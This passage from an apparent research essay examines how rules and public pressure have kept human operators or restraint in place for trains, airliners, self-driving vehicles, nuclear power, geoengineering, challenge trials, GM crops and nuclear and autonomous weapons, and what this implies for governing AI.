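The case for a second person rests on research into what crews do and on stories from people who have worked in them. A former engineer told the FRA about a child on the track who did not react to the train's horn or bell. The conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and waved the child away. Others described conductors uncoupling a stopped train to let an ambulance through a level crossing. Positive Train Control, the main automatic safety system on American railways, is designed to prevent collisions and speeding, but the FRA listed eight safety functions that conductors perform and the system doesn't, such as setting a handbrake.

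Accident statistics give the rule much less support. In 2019 the FRA could not find one accident in 17 years of data that a second crew member would have prevented. In 2024 it cited a rise of more than 40% in the rate of accidents caused by human error between 2013 and 2022. Judge Elizabeth Branch, dissenting in the Eleventh Circuit, objected that the agency never connected the increase to crew size. Her objection is strong because the largest railways run all their main-line trains with at least two people, so most of the extra accidents presumably happened with a second person on board.

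The absence of accidents doesn't prove that one-person trains are safe either, because disasters are too rare. Suppose a two-person train has a disaster once in a million trips and a one-person train is ten times as dangerous. There would be a 37% chance (e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37) of no disasters in 100,000 one-person trips. A railway with few one-person trains could therefore run them for years without learning whether they were much more dangerous.

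When the evidence on safety is inconclusive, the outcome depends on which side bears the burden of proof. In 2019 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) wanted proof that one-person train crews were more dangerous than two-person crews, found none and dropped its proposed crew-size rule. In 2024, although the evidence had barely changed, it required railways to prove that one-person crews were as safe.

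On 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the Federal Railroad Administration's (FRA) two-person crew rule by two votes to one. The majority asked whether the FRA had acted reasonably, which is much easier to show than that a second person prevents accidents. It held that a safety agency may act before a disaster provides statistics. Judge Branch, dissenting, would have struck the rule down because the FRA had not properly explained its change of mind and had left labour costs out of its estimate. The agency put the cost at $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for keeping exceptions and applying for approval, reasoning that a railway already using two people would pay nothing extra. The railways wanted it to count the wages they would have saved by switching to one.

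The victory may not last. Curley (2026) reported on 25 September, in *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule*, that industry groups had asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. A later administration could also begin a new rulemaking, because the FRA set the minimum under its general safety powers. The National Taxpayers Union, which opposes the rule, notes in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that Congress has declined to write a minimum into law.

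### One pilot in the cruise

Airliners on long flights carry extra pilots so that two can stay at the controls while others rest. Manufacturers and airlines have been interested in a cheaper arrangement where one pilot flies alone during the cruise, the long and usually quiet middle of a flight, while the other sleeps. Both would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing. A more ambitious version would have only one pilot on board.

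The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to lead a study of both ideas. The researchers held workshops, surveyed pilots, consulted manufacturers and ran simulator experiments to find out whether one pilot in the cruise, helped by better automation or support from the ground, could be as safe as two.

In June 2025 they concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate equal safety. They identified five main problems:

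- The aircraft may not detect that its only waking pilot has become incapacitated.
- A pilot alone for hours can become tired and drowsy.
- The resting pilot may be groggy for some time after waking, which is dangerous if the reason for waking is an emergency.
- Nobody is there to catch the active pilot's mistakes.
- The pilot at the controls sometimes needs the toilet.

The evidence on pilot incapacitation is better than anything the FRA had on train crews. American accident data from 1980 to 1989 include 32 cases of incapacitated pilots on charter and similar flights, with 32 deaths, all on aircraft with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases in the same period, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely each time. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) use these figures in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* to show the value of a second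 pilot. The comparison is imperfect because charter aircraft differ from airliners in many ways besides the number of pilots, and accident records may omit lone pilots who recovered in time to land.

Milder impairment seems to be far more common. Complete medical incapacitation happens less than once in a million flight hours, but pilots in the project's survey reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every thousand hours. The survey didn't define "subtle", so the answers probably include many cases of ordinary tiredness, and they leave out cases that colleagues missed. Even a hundredth of the reported rate would be a serious problem for a pilot flying alone.

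An alerter would be less useful in an aircraft than in a train. A train can stop if its engineer doesn't respond, but an aircraft has to keep flying until someone or something lands it. Rutten and colleagues note that cameras and body-worn sensors can't yet detect incapacitation well enough, and that European data-protection law restricts collecting such information.

After the study, EASA shifted its rulemaking to advanced cockpit technology for flights that still have two pilots. It may consider one-pilot concepts later, if a "smart cockpit" is first shown to improve safety in normal two-pilot operations.

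Single-pilot airliners face two regulatory barriers in the EU. An aircraft's certification sets the minimum crew that can fly it safely, so the manufacturer would have to show that one pilot is enough. The EU would also have to change a separate operating rule that requires two pilots in large airliners. Some small aircraft, including a few light jets, already fly commercially with one pilot. The rules are stricter for large aircraft partly because a crash can kill ten or a hundred times as many people.

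Pilots' unions in Europe and North America campaigned against the proposal, and passengers would probably have disliked it. But EASA's stated reasons are all about safety, and its conclusion did not depend on a vote or a boycott. Because the existing rule would stay in place unless the industry's evidence was good enough, opponents would succeed if that evidence fell short.

### Driverless trucks and taxis

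The stage at which regulators can block a self-driving vehicle depends on the country. The law review article *Regulating Robotaxis* explains that European authorities approve a vehicle's design before it can be sold, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards. In the US, it is therefore mostly up to the states whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads.

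California's Department of Motor Vehicles had rules that kept self-driving vehicles weighing more than about 4.5 tonnes off public roads. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, wanted the legislature to require a human on board before those rules changed. In 2023 large majorities of both parties passed a bill requiring a trained safety operator in heavy autonomous vehicles. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying the department already had the authority it needed. Legislators passed another bill in 2024, and he vetoed that too. They could have overridden him with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but the legislature hasn't overridden a governor for more than forty years.

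Both vetoes left the department's ban on driverless trucks in place. In 2025 the department proposed replacing the ban with permits issued in stages, beginning with tests that have a safety driver on board. The bills would have taken the decision on whether to allow driverless trucks away from the department and given drivers a guarantee that only the legislature could remove. Newsom separately asked the state's labour agency to look at how driverless trucks would affect employment.

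In New York, by contrast, traffic law is written for a driver with a hand on the wheel, so a company needs the legislature to change the law before it can run driverless taxis. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City, then withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature. Taxi drivers and their allies did not need to pass a law to keep drivers at the wheel, whereas the Boston city councillors who proposed in 2025 to require a human safety operator in autonomous vehicles had to win a vote for a new restriction.

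Robotaxis spread in California without a comparable operator rule, despite the public unease described earlier. *Regulating Robotaxis* gives a reason to think timing matters. It favors robotaxis and doesn't argue for keeping a driver, but it points out that a few fleet owners are easier to regulate than tens of millions of motorists, and that the opportunity to regulate them passes once the service is popular. In many cities, Uber built up its business before governments could enforce their old rules or write new ones. A legislator willing to require a safety operator in a hundred experimental cars may hesitate when voters use the service to get home.

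### Why some operators stayed

Human operators were most secure where the law already required them and companies needed permission to remove them, as with airline pilots and New York's taxi drivers. American train crews had no federal minimum size until eleven years after the Lac-Mégantic derailment. In California, the legislature twice passed bills requiring a human operator in self-driving trucks, but the governor vetoed both, preferring to leave the matter to the Department of Motor Vehicles.

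Public opinion was in the background in all these disputes, but organised groups attended hearings, filed comments and went to court year after year. SMART-TD (2025), the conductors' union, described its lawyer arguing for the crew rule alongside the government's lawyer. A conductor has reason to follow a rulemaking for a decade, while a resident who would like a second person on the train does not. But unions rarely had the power to decide the outcome. They needed three state governments to defeat the 2019 withdrawal and a sympathetic FRA to write the rule.

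A requirement for a second person is also easier to check than subtler forms of oversight, because an inspector can count the people on board. It is much harder to check whether those people are paying attention.

Since unions did so much to secure these rules, critics can reasonably ask whether the rules protect safety or jobs. One test is whether a company can remove the operator if it shows that the alternative is equally safe. There would be no reason to allow that in a rule meant only to protect jobs. The 2024 crew rule passes this test as written, and so does EASA's approach, since better technology could eventually make it possible to remove the second pilot. The BLET, the engineers' union, wants permanent protection for both a certified engineer and a certified conductor. If that meant keeping both even after a railway had proved one-person operation equally safe, the rule would protect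 jobs rather than safety.

For now the train rule probably protects both jobs and safety. It keeps conductors in work, and the stories about the child and the ambulance give some reason to think that conductors prevent harm. But paying a second crew member also creates a safety risk if it makes rail freight more expensive and customers move their goods to the roads. The railways submitted a study to the FRA on how automation could give trucks an advantage in labour costs. Trucks share the road with cars and cyclists, so requiring two people on every train while allowing trucks to run with nobody aboard could make freight transport more dangerous overall.

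## When has public opposition held back a whole technology?

A rule on crew size requires a second person on a train but still lets the train run. Opponents of some technologies have gone further, keeping the technology out of use or slowing its spread for decades. AI Impacts, a research group concerned with the future of AI, collects such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project covers situations where someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held off because of the harm it might do to others.

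Jeffrey Heninger wrote the project's case studies on nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. His colleague Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from them in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* The table gives Heninger's estimates of what society lost by holding them back.

| Technology | Estimated loss | Main objectors | Who could refuse |
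|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the US | Tens of billions of dollars and thousands or tens of thousands of lives a year | Local protesters, environmental groups | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Nuclear power in Germany (closing half the plants) | About $3.4 billion and 1,100 lives a year | Protesters, the Green Party | The national government |
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year worldwide by mid-century | Most climate scientists, environmental and indigenous groups | Funding agencies, advisory committees, governments |
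| COVID-19 challenge trials | Trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands or millions of lives worldwide | Critics on ethical grounds | Ethics boards, drug regulators |

### Nuclear power

The American anti-nuclear movement began with local protests, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023). In the early 1960s, protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, and campaigns like theirs grew into national organisations. They never won a national ban, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half finished. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. After 1978, companies did not begin another reactor that they would finish until 2013, when work started on two in Georgia.

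To estimate the loss, Heninger supposes that reactors replace coal in generating a fifth of American electricity and that, under better rules, they cost $20 less per megawatt-hour. That would save $16 billion a year (800 million megawatt-hours × $20) and about 20,000 lives otherwise lost to coal smoke. If the reactors replaced natural gas instead, they would save about 2,000 lives and very little money.

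Other researchers confirm that building costs rose sharply, but they don't attribute all of the increase to safety rules. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, found that the cost of an American plant more than doubled with each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity. For one type of plant, indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. A government database listed many causes for the rise in indirect costs, including new safety rules, constantly changing designs, poor lead times and low morale. Korzekwa's claim that safety oversight raised American building costs tenfold is therefore too strong.

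Costs were also climbing before the strictest rules arrived. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites a rise of 15–20% in the year to March 1968, some of which affected power plants of every kind. But *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found higher building costs for nuclear plants, but not for coal plants, in states with stronger environmental politics. General inflation can't explain that difference. Opposition probably raised costs, though nobody has measured well by how much.

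Korzekwa argues that opposition then kept nuclear power expensive by limiting how many plants companies built. Manufacturers usually learn to make something more cheaply as they make more of it. Under one guideline for reactors, each doubling of total output cuts costs by 6%, so five doublings cut them by 27%. When opponents stop construction early, manufacturers miss out on these savings. The technology stays expensive, buyers choose something else, and companies build even fewer plants.

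Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, offer some support for this. They compared 349 reactors in seven countries and found that costs rose much less outside the US, and fell continuously in South Korea. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, object that the earlier paper excludes interest and ignores problems in the French data. Interest accumulates when a protest or a new rule delays a plant, so excluding it probably understates the cost of opposition.

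The American record is harder to reconcile with Korzekwa's argument. Eash-Gates and colleagues studied four standard reactor designs and found that each became more expensive as companies built more of them. For three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. Building more reactors might have raised costs further unless regulators had also stopped changing the rules.

### Accidents and votes

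Italy and its neighbour France made opposite choices about nuclear power. In 1987, the year after the reactor explosion at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, 70–80% of Italian voters took the anti-nuclear side in a referendum, and Italy had shut all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new plants, but 94% of voters rejected them in 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan. France's government had committed to nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis without a public or parliamentary debate, and French protests achieved much less. By the time of Chernobyl, reactors already supplied most of France's electricity, so abandoning them would have been far more disruptive than it was in Italy.

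International data also suggest that the political system matters. In a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) found that the growth of nuclear power dropped worldwide after Chernobyl, mainly because of democracies. They attribute this to fossil-fuel interests as well as voters. Fossil-fuel companies gave more money to American politicians after the accident, and their donations were associated with more votes against nuclear power only after it. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became more likely to speak against nuclear power, but not more likely to speak about other safety issues. Public fear may have been so effective partly because a rival industry could use it.

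Nuclear power's expansion would probably have slowed somewhat in the 1990s even without Chernobyl or public fear, because few new markets remained. A study described by IIIEE, an environmental institute at Lund University in Sweden, found that nearly every large or rich country with fast-growing electricity demand had adopted nuclear power by the 1980s. The exceptions had very large fossil-fuel resources.

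Korzekwa isn't sure whether accidents create opposition or just give existing opponents a memorable example. Evidence from Sweden helps answer this, because Chernobyl's fallout landed unevenly across the country. In *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents*, Mehic (2023) allowed for people's earlier views and found that voters in areas with more fallout were more likely to choose the Green Party. Resistance to nuclear energy also increased there, mainly among people who followed local media closely, so the accident itself evidently changed minds.

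Opposition lasts for decades only if people keep remembering the accident that caused it. Campaigners bring it up whenever somebody proposes a reactor, and a new accident revives the fear. Fukushima did so in Germany, and the government responded by deciding to close every nuclear plant. But memories can fade, and Heinberg (2026), in *Small Modular Nuclear Reactors are a Dead End*, concedes that far more Americans approve of nuclear energy than a decade or two ago. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, argue that the push to power AI is now undermining nuclear regulation.

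### Geoengineering

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the planet to counteract climate change. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023), Heninger studied one form, spraying fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. He puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the benefit. His estimate of the benefit is for mid-century, so hardly anyone has lost it yet. He also considers the risks much smaller than those of letting warming continue, which is disputable. Skeptical Science, a climate science website, warns that spraying would disrupt rainfall, might damage the ozone layer, and wouldn't stop the oceans from becoming more acidic.

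Until 2006, scientists treated solar geoengineering as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year. That year Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning atmospheric chemist, wrote about it in a climate journal, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. But Heninger counted only two attempts at outdoor experiments between 2010 and early 2023, and neither went ahead.

Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, and funding agencies listen to them, so there is little money for experiments. If somebody proposes one anyway, campaigners lobby the committee or government that has to approve it. Because nobody has tested the technology outdoors, large countries hesitate to use it, and opponents of the next experiment can point out that nobody has shown it to be safe. Even successful experiments would leave some doubts, because a small test can show how the sprayed particles behave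 but not what years of spraying would do to the monsoon.

Harvard University's SCoPEx geoengineering project shows how little it can take to stop an experiment. The researchers planned a balloon flight over northern Sweden in 2021 to test equipment, without releasing any particles, but hadn't consulted the Saami, the region's indigenous people. The Saami Council and environmental groups objected, the project's advisory committee recommended a delay, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. Global Resilience Institute's *An Indigenous Group’s Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice* also reports the scientists' reply that not doing the research could be riskier, since the world might one day need the technology urgently.

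A taboo is less effective on entrepreneurs than on people who need the respect and money of other scientists. In April 2022 the start-up Make Sunsets launched balloons containing sulphur dioxide over Baja California, as Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* recounts. CleanTechnica (2026) complains that private companies such as Stardust face little regulation and have no legal duty to submit to public scrutiny.

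### Human challenge trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people a vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who catches the disease. In a human challenge trial, they expose volunteers to the disease on purpose, which requires fewer people and takes about two months.

AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that challenge trials could have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by two months. Over 25 months, the pandemic cost the US about $10–22 trillion and killed 1.1–1.4 million people there. The paper spreads these losses evenly, so two months account for $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 deaths. A different method, comparing deaths before and after the vaccines, gives only 20,000 deaths. The paper then scales up the American figures to estimate the worldwide losses.

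The two-month figure is doubtful because it depends on researchers having finished their preparation by July 2020, when the ordinary trials began. But Heninger also says that preparation takes at least eight months, and typically 12 to 18. Eight months from March 2020 is November, when the ordinary trials were already producing results, so a challenge trial would have saved no time. Heninger describes a faster plan that skips the preparation and exposes volunteers directly to sick people, but he calls it very speculative.

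In the US, medical researchers need approval from an institutional review board, a committee that judges whether a study is ethical. Congress created these boards in 1974 after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The boards still apply the caution that those scandals produced, regardless of what the public wants at the time. During the Covid-19 pandemic, 38,000 people from 166 countries volunteered for challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately expose participants to a disease.

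A board has more to fear from approving a trial than from refusing it. If a trial leads to a vaccine, the researchers get the credit, but if a volunteer dies, people blame the board as well as the researchers. If the board refuses a trial that would have saved 10,000 people, nobody can identify those people, so their families don't know to complain. Heninger adds that boards don't have to justify their decisions and researchers can't appeal. Refusing is therefore often safest for the board, even when it is worst for patients. Korzekwa thinks regulators in general face the same lopsided incentive, and that this helps them resist even very large sums of money.

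This incentive doesn't always prevail. Researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018. A British team deliberately infected volunteers with COVID-19 in 2021, though only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

### Modified crops on two continents

*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by AI Impacts, lists genetically modified organisms "in some countries" as a plausible case that AI Impacts hasn't investigated. American farmers began planting modified crops widely in 1996, and more than 90% of the country's maize, soybeans and cotton is now modified. Farmers in the European Union grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

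Timing probably explains part of the difference. Genetically modified soybeans reached European shops in 1996, as the "mad cow" crisis was undermining trust in official assurances about food. Protesters tore up test fields, and supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products.

The rules also differed. American regulators handled the new crops under existing laws and treated them much like conventional ones. The EU required a specific authorisation for each crop, which let its governments block them, and they approved no more between 1998 and 2004. Since 2015 each country has also been able to ban cultivation in its own territory, even of crops the EU has authorised.

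Many Americans also tell pollsters that they doubt genetically modified food is safe, so Americans and Europeans probably differ less in their attitudes than in what their farmers grow. Americans were eating modified food before most of them had an opinion about it, and federal law didn't require a label until 2022. The EU still imports millions of tonnes of modified soybeans for animal feed, and it doesn't require a label on meat from animals that eat them.

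### What a list of successes can't show

AI Impacts searched for technologies that people had resisted, so its cases show that restraint is possible, but not how often opposition succeeds. To estimate that, researchers would also have to count the technologies that spread despite opposition, such as in vitro fertilisation and street cameras.

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes a bias in the other direction, arguing that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but forget technologies that nobody built. He gives many examples. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns restricted firearms for 250 years. The US, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust", and nobody built the bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Most of the countries that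 considered or began nuclear weapons programmes abandoned them.

Maas is right that restraint is more common than people assume, but few of the cases he lists had much to do with public demand. He attributes many of them to cost, political instability or infighting among officials, and only a few to treaties, reputation, public pressure or real concern about risk. Some causes are also hard to establish. Maas says Americans gave up electric cars in the early 1900s because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better suited to touring, but petrol cars could also go much further without stopping, which may have mattered more.

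Korzekwa's own biggest doubt is whether anyone was strongly tempted to go ahead. A technology is easier to give up when most of its value would go to others. Geoengineering might be worth trillions to the world, but Heninger puts a large country's net gain at around $10 billion a year. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everyone, but the reactor's owner can't charge them for it. Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions in extra profit from an earlier vaccine, but Korzekwa doubts it because demand wasn't changing that quickly.

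Restraint in one country also does little to restrain others. While construction nearly stopped in Western democracies, China built reactors in four to six years for about $2 billion each, according to Makarin and colleagues. Scientific norms cross borders more easily, but governments can hide their violations. Korzekwa's best example is the Soviet Union, which joined the treaty banning biological weapons in the 1970s and secretly expanded its own programme. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed bad meat. Soviet citizens could hardly oppose a programme they didn't know existed, and such a programme is much easier to hide than a nuclear power station.

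### Held back, but not made safe

Opposition can keep people from using a technology without making them any safer. When Germany closed half of its nuclear plants, fossil fuels replaced some of their electricity. In the estimates that Heninger cites, the closures added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and the extra air pollution killed 1,100 more people a year. Avoiding accidents and nuclear waste was worth about $0.2 billion.

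Makarin and colleagues estimate that the worldwide slowdown in reactor construction after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life through air pollution. They warn against taking the number literally, and they couldn't reliably estimate how many accidents the slowdown prevented. But they found that democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement because there were no new ones to replace them, and that these old reactors were more likely to have accidents. Opposition to new reactors may therefore have made existing ones more dangerous.

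Korzekwa thinks Chernobyl was a strong argument for designing reactors responsibly, but much of the public took it as an argument for abolishing them. Engineers studied every reactor of the Chernobyl type and upgraded it to correct the design faults. In the terms used earlier, the upgrades restrained misbehaviour, while the Italian referendum restrained use.

### Do the lessons carry over to AI?

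The project aimed to learn how public attitudes might affect dangerous AI. Korzekwa expects social norms to matter most. A company that built a reactor without a licence would be ruined, and he thinks the world would be much safer if people felt the same way about building AI against regulations. He sees no reason why people would stop blaming regulators more for harm than for lost benefits. He thinks the lessons of nuclear power will apply better if powerful AI needs large facilities and easily tracked equipment than if anyone can build it from common parts.

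He also gives reasons for doubt. The taboo on geoengineering worked while the field was tiny, but many people have already built careers in AI. An inspector can recognise a nuclear power plant early in its construction, whereas a data centre training an AI model may look just like one updating a search engine. Companies can probably profit more easily from AI than from cleaner air or a cooler planet. And limits on deployment may not slow AI much, because developers might be able to make a dangerous system more capable without releasing it.

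Maas adds that restraint was easier when a technology was expected to make no profit until it was complete, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022, he considered all three conditions weak or absent for AI. Public dislike of AI has since become common in polls, but AI companies also have many more paying customers.

Korzekwa's most serious worry is how much failure the world could tolerate. Somebody who fears nuclear waste probably thinks two plants are about twice as bad as one, so blocking half of them would remove about half the danger. If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, blocking half of such systems would achieve much less. Makarin and colleagues counted 441 nuclear reactors still working in 30 countries after decades of protests, referendums and stricter rules.

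## Did public demand keep nuclear and autonomous weapons under human control?

The public has fewer chances to insist on human control of weapons than of nuclear reactors. Opponents of a reactor can appeal to the agency that licenses it, but an army needs no outside licence for a weapon and can keep its controls secret. Still, as far as outsiders know, no government has let a machine decide alone to launch a nuclear weapon. Whether public demand contributed to that depends on who wanted each safeguard and why.

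### Who wanted control over the bomb?

On 10 August 1945, the day after the United States bombed Nagasaki, President Harry Truman ordered his generals not to drop another atomic bomb without his permission. He told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible, and later said that he didn't want some lieutenant colonel deciding when to drop an atomic bomb. The public wasn't asking him to stop, and in a Gallup poll that month, 85% of Americans approved of the bombings. Truman's order grew into a lasting principle, *civilian release authority*, under which the armed forces may use a nuclear weapon only after an elected leader releases it.

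His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, loosened the principle in the late 1950s by giving certain senior commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. He did so because a surprise attack on Washington might leave nobody alive to give the order. The government kept the advance permission secret from voters for decades.

The next safeguard came from a small group of insiders. By 1960 the US had placed nuclear weapons on allied aircraft in Europe, sometimes guarded by a single American sentry. Members of the congressional committee on atomic energy toured the bases and became alarmed that an ally, or one disobedient officer, could take a weapon and use it. Weapons scientists proposed a lock that prevents a weapon from arming until someone enters a code held at a higher level. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered the locks for the weapons in Europe.

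Many commanders disliked code locks on nuclear weapons because a missing code could stop them from firing in a war. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that the Air Force kept the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the locks on these missiles restrained nobody for over a decade.

The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the problem "always/never": leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they give the order and never to work otherwise. Leaders had a strong reason of their own to keep humans in control, and mostly wanted that control for themselves, because a leader who loses control of nuclear weapons also loses control over whether the country goes to war.

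### The false alarm of 1983 and the Perimeter system

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the US had launched one missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real, and he told them it was false. He made that judgment because he doubted the Americans would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, the satellite system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

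Petrov had no power to launch anything, and officers above him would still have had to judge the warning, so the popular claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is too strong. But those officers would have had only minutes, in a year when Soviet leaders seriously feared an American first strike. Soviet commanders had their own reason to put a person between the satellites and the leadership, because retaliating against an attack that wasn't happening would have destroyed their country too. The Soviet public knew nothing about the incident until the 1990s.

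The Soviet leadership also worried that American missiles would kill them before they could order retaliation. As the journalist David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009), designers considered a fully automatic system that would retaliate without anybody's approval, but the leadership rejected it. Perimeter, the system that entered service in 1985, was semi-automatic. Leaders had to activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership, a small crew of officers in a deep bunker would decide whether to send launch orders to the surviving missiles.

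Perimeter probably made a leader's decision about whether to launch safer, because a leader who is sure of being able to retaliate can wait to find out whether sensors have mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. The bunker crew is a less reassuring safeguard. They would have been cut off from everyone, with explosions overhead, and they had been trained to launch, so it's hard to say whether they would have examined the decision or just approved it. The public again played no part in keeping the crew in the system. Western readers learned about Perimeter in 1993, two years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

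### What protest achieved

Public pressure had more influence over nuclear testing. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash, and one of the crew died. Scientists later found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. Large protest movements grew in Japan, Britain and the US, and in 1963 the American, British and Soviet governments agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Confronting the Bomb* (2009), gives the protesters much of the credit. President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also had their own reason to agree, because they had come close to war over Cuba the year before.

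The treaty reduced the harm that had frightened people, but it did little to slow the arms race. Testing continued underground, and the US carried out most of its tests after signing.

Some historians and political scientists also credit the public with helping to create a taboo on using nuclear weapons at all. Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that the taboo came from protest movements and from non-nuclear states that campaigned at the UN. Her best evidence is that leaders complained about it. In 1953 Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they somehow had to destroy the taboo, which would have been unnecessary if only military considerations had been holding them back.

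The nuclear taboo may be weaker among the public than among officials. In a survey published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike would save 20,000 American soldiers. Nearly 60% approved of the strike even if it killed two million Iranian civilians. People might recoil from a real proposal, but the result suggests that a president who wanted to break the taboo could find support.

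A taboo on using nuclear weapons is also different from human control over them. The taboo may discourage a president from starting a nuclear war, but it can't help an officer decide whether a computer's warning of an attack is real.

### Control or luck?

In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single simple switch had prevented one of them from exploding. Cases like this and Petrov's have led scholars such as Benoît Pelopidas to argue that the world owes its survival partly to luck, and that people who credit control alone will become overconfident. Petrov later put the odds of a false alarm at about even. He also thought that his colleagues, whose training was more purely military, might have reported an attack, so the outcome may have depended on who was on duty.

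The reply is that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and that this is still evidence even if some of the escapes were lucky. It can be put in numbers. Suppose the chance of nuclear use had been the same every year, and independent from one year to the next:

| Chance of nuclear use per year | Chance of 81 years without it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 92% |

The record therefore makes an annual risk of 5% hard to believe. But it would not be surprising if the risk were 1% or 0.1%, and the difference matters because a 1% annual risk amounts to a 56% chance of nuclear use over the next 81 years. The calculation may also understate past risk. An all-out nuclear war could have left few people alive to make the calculation, so survivors would tend to see a record without nuclear use even if the risk had been high. This objection is weaker for limited use, such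 as a single bomb in the Korean War, because most of the world would have survived to record it.

Near-accidents provide information about risk that the absence of a catastrophe doesn't. An incident in which several safeguards remained suggests a lower risk than one in which a single switch prevented a detonation, as at Goldsboro. The 1983 alarm is harder to judge because nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported it differently. Neither incident gives much reason to credit public demand, since the public learned of both years later.

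### Promises about AI and nuclear launch

In 2022 the US, Britain and France each committed to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden of the US and Xi Jinping of China affirmed the same principle at a meeting in Peru on 16 November 2024. That December, Congress used the annual defence act to make it US policy that AI must not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. An earlier bill would have gone further by denying federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but that Congress ended without passing it.

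None of these promises comes with inspections, and the US-China one is a statement by two leaders, not a treaty. The US, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states, also voted against a 2025 UN General Assembly resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. The resolution, which isn't binding, passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. It covered whole command systems, not just the decision to launch, so a government could vote against it without wanting machines to make that decision.

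The promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launches are nevertheless fairly believable, because leaders give up little by keeping them. A president who let software make the launch decision would give up the power that presidents since Truman have guarded most closely. It is harder to keep human judgment in the advice a president receives. If AI sorts the satellite data and recommends a response, the president still decides, but there may be no one like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a 1983 missile warning to be false, to question the AI's analysis.

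### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving the strike. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Leaders have less reason to insist on controlling each autonomous weapon than each nuclear weapon, because one mistaken drone strike is unlikely to destroy their own country. Human control of autonomous weapons therefore depends more on public demand.

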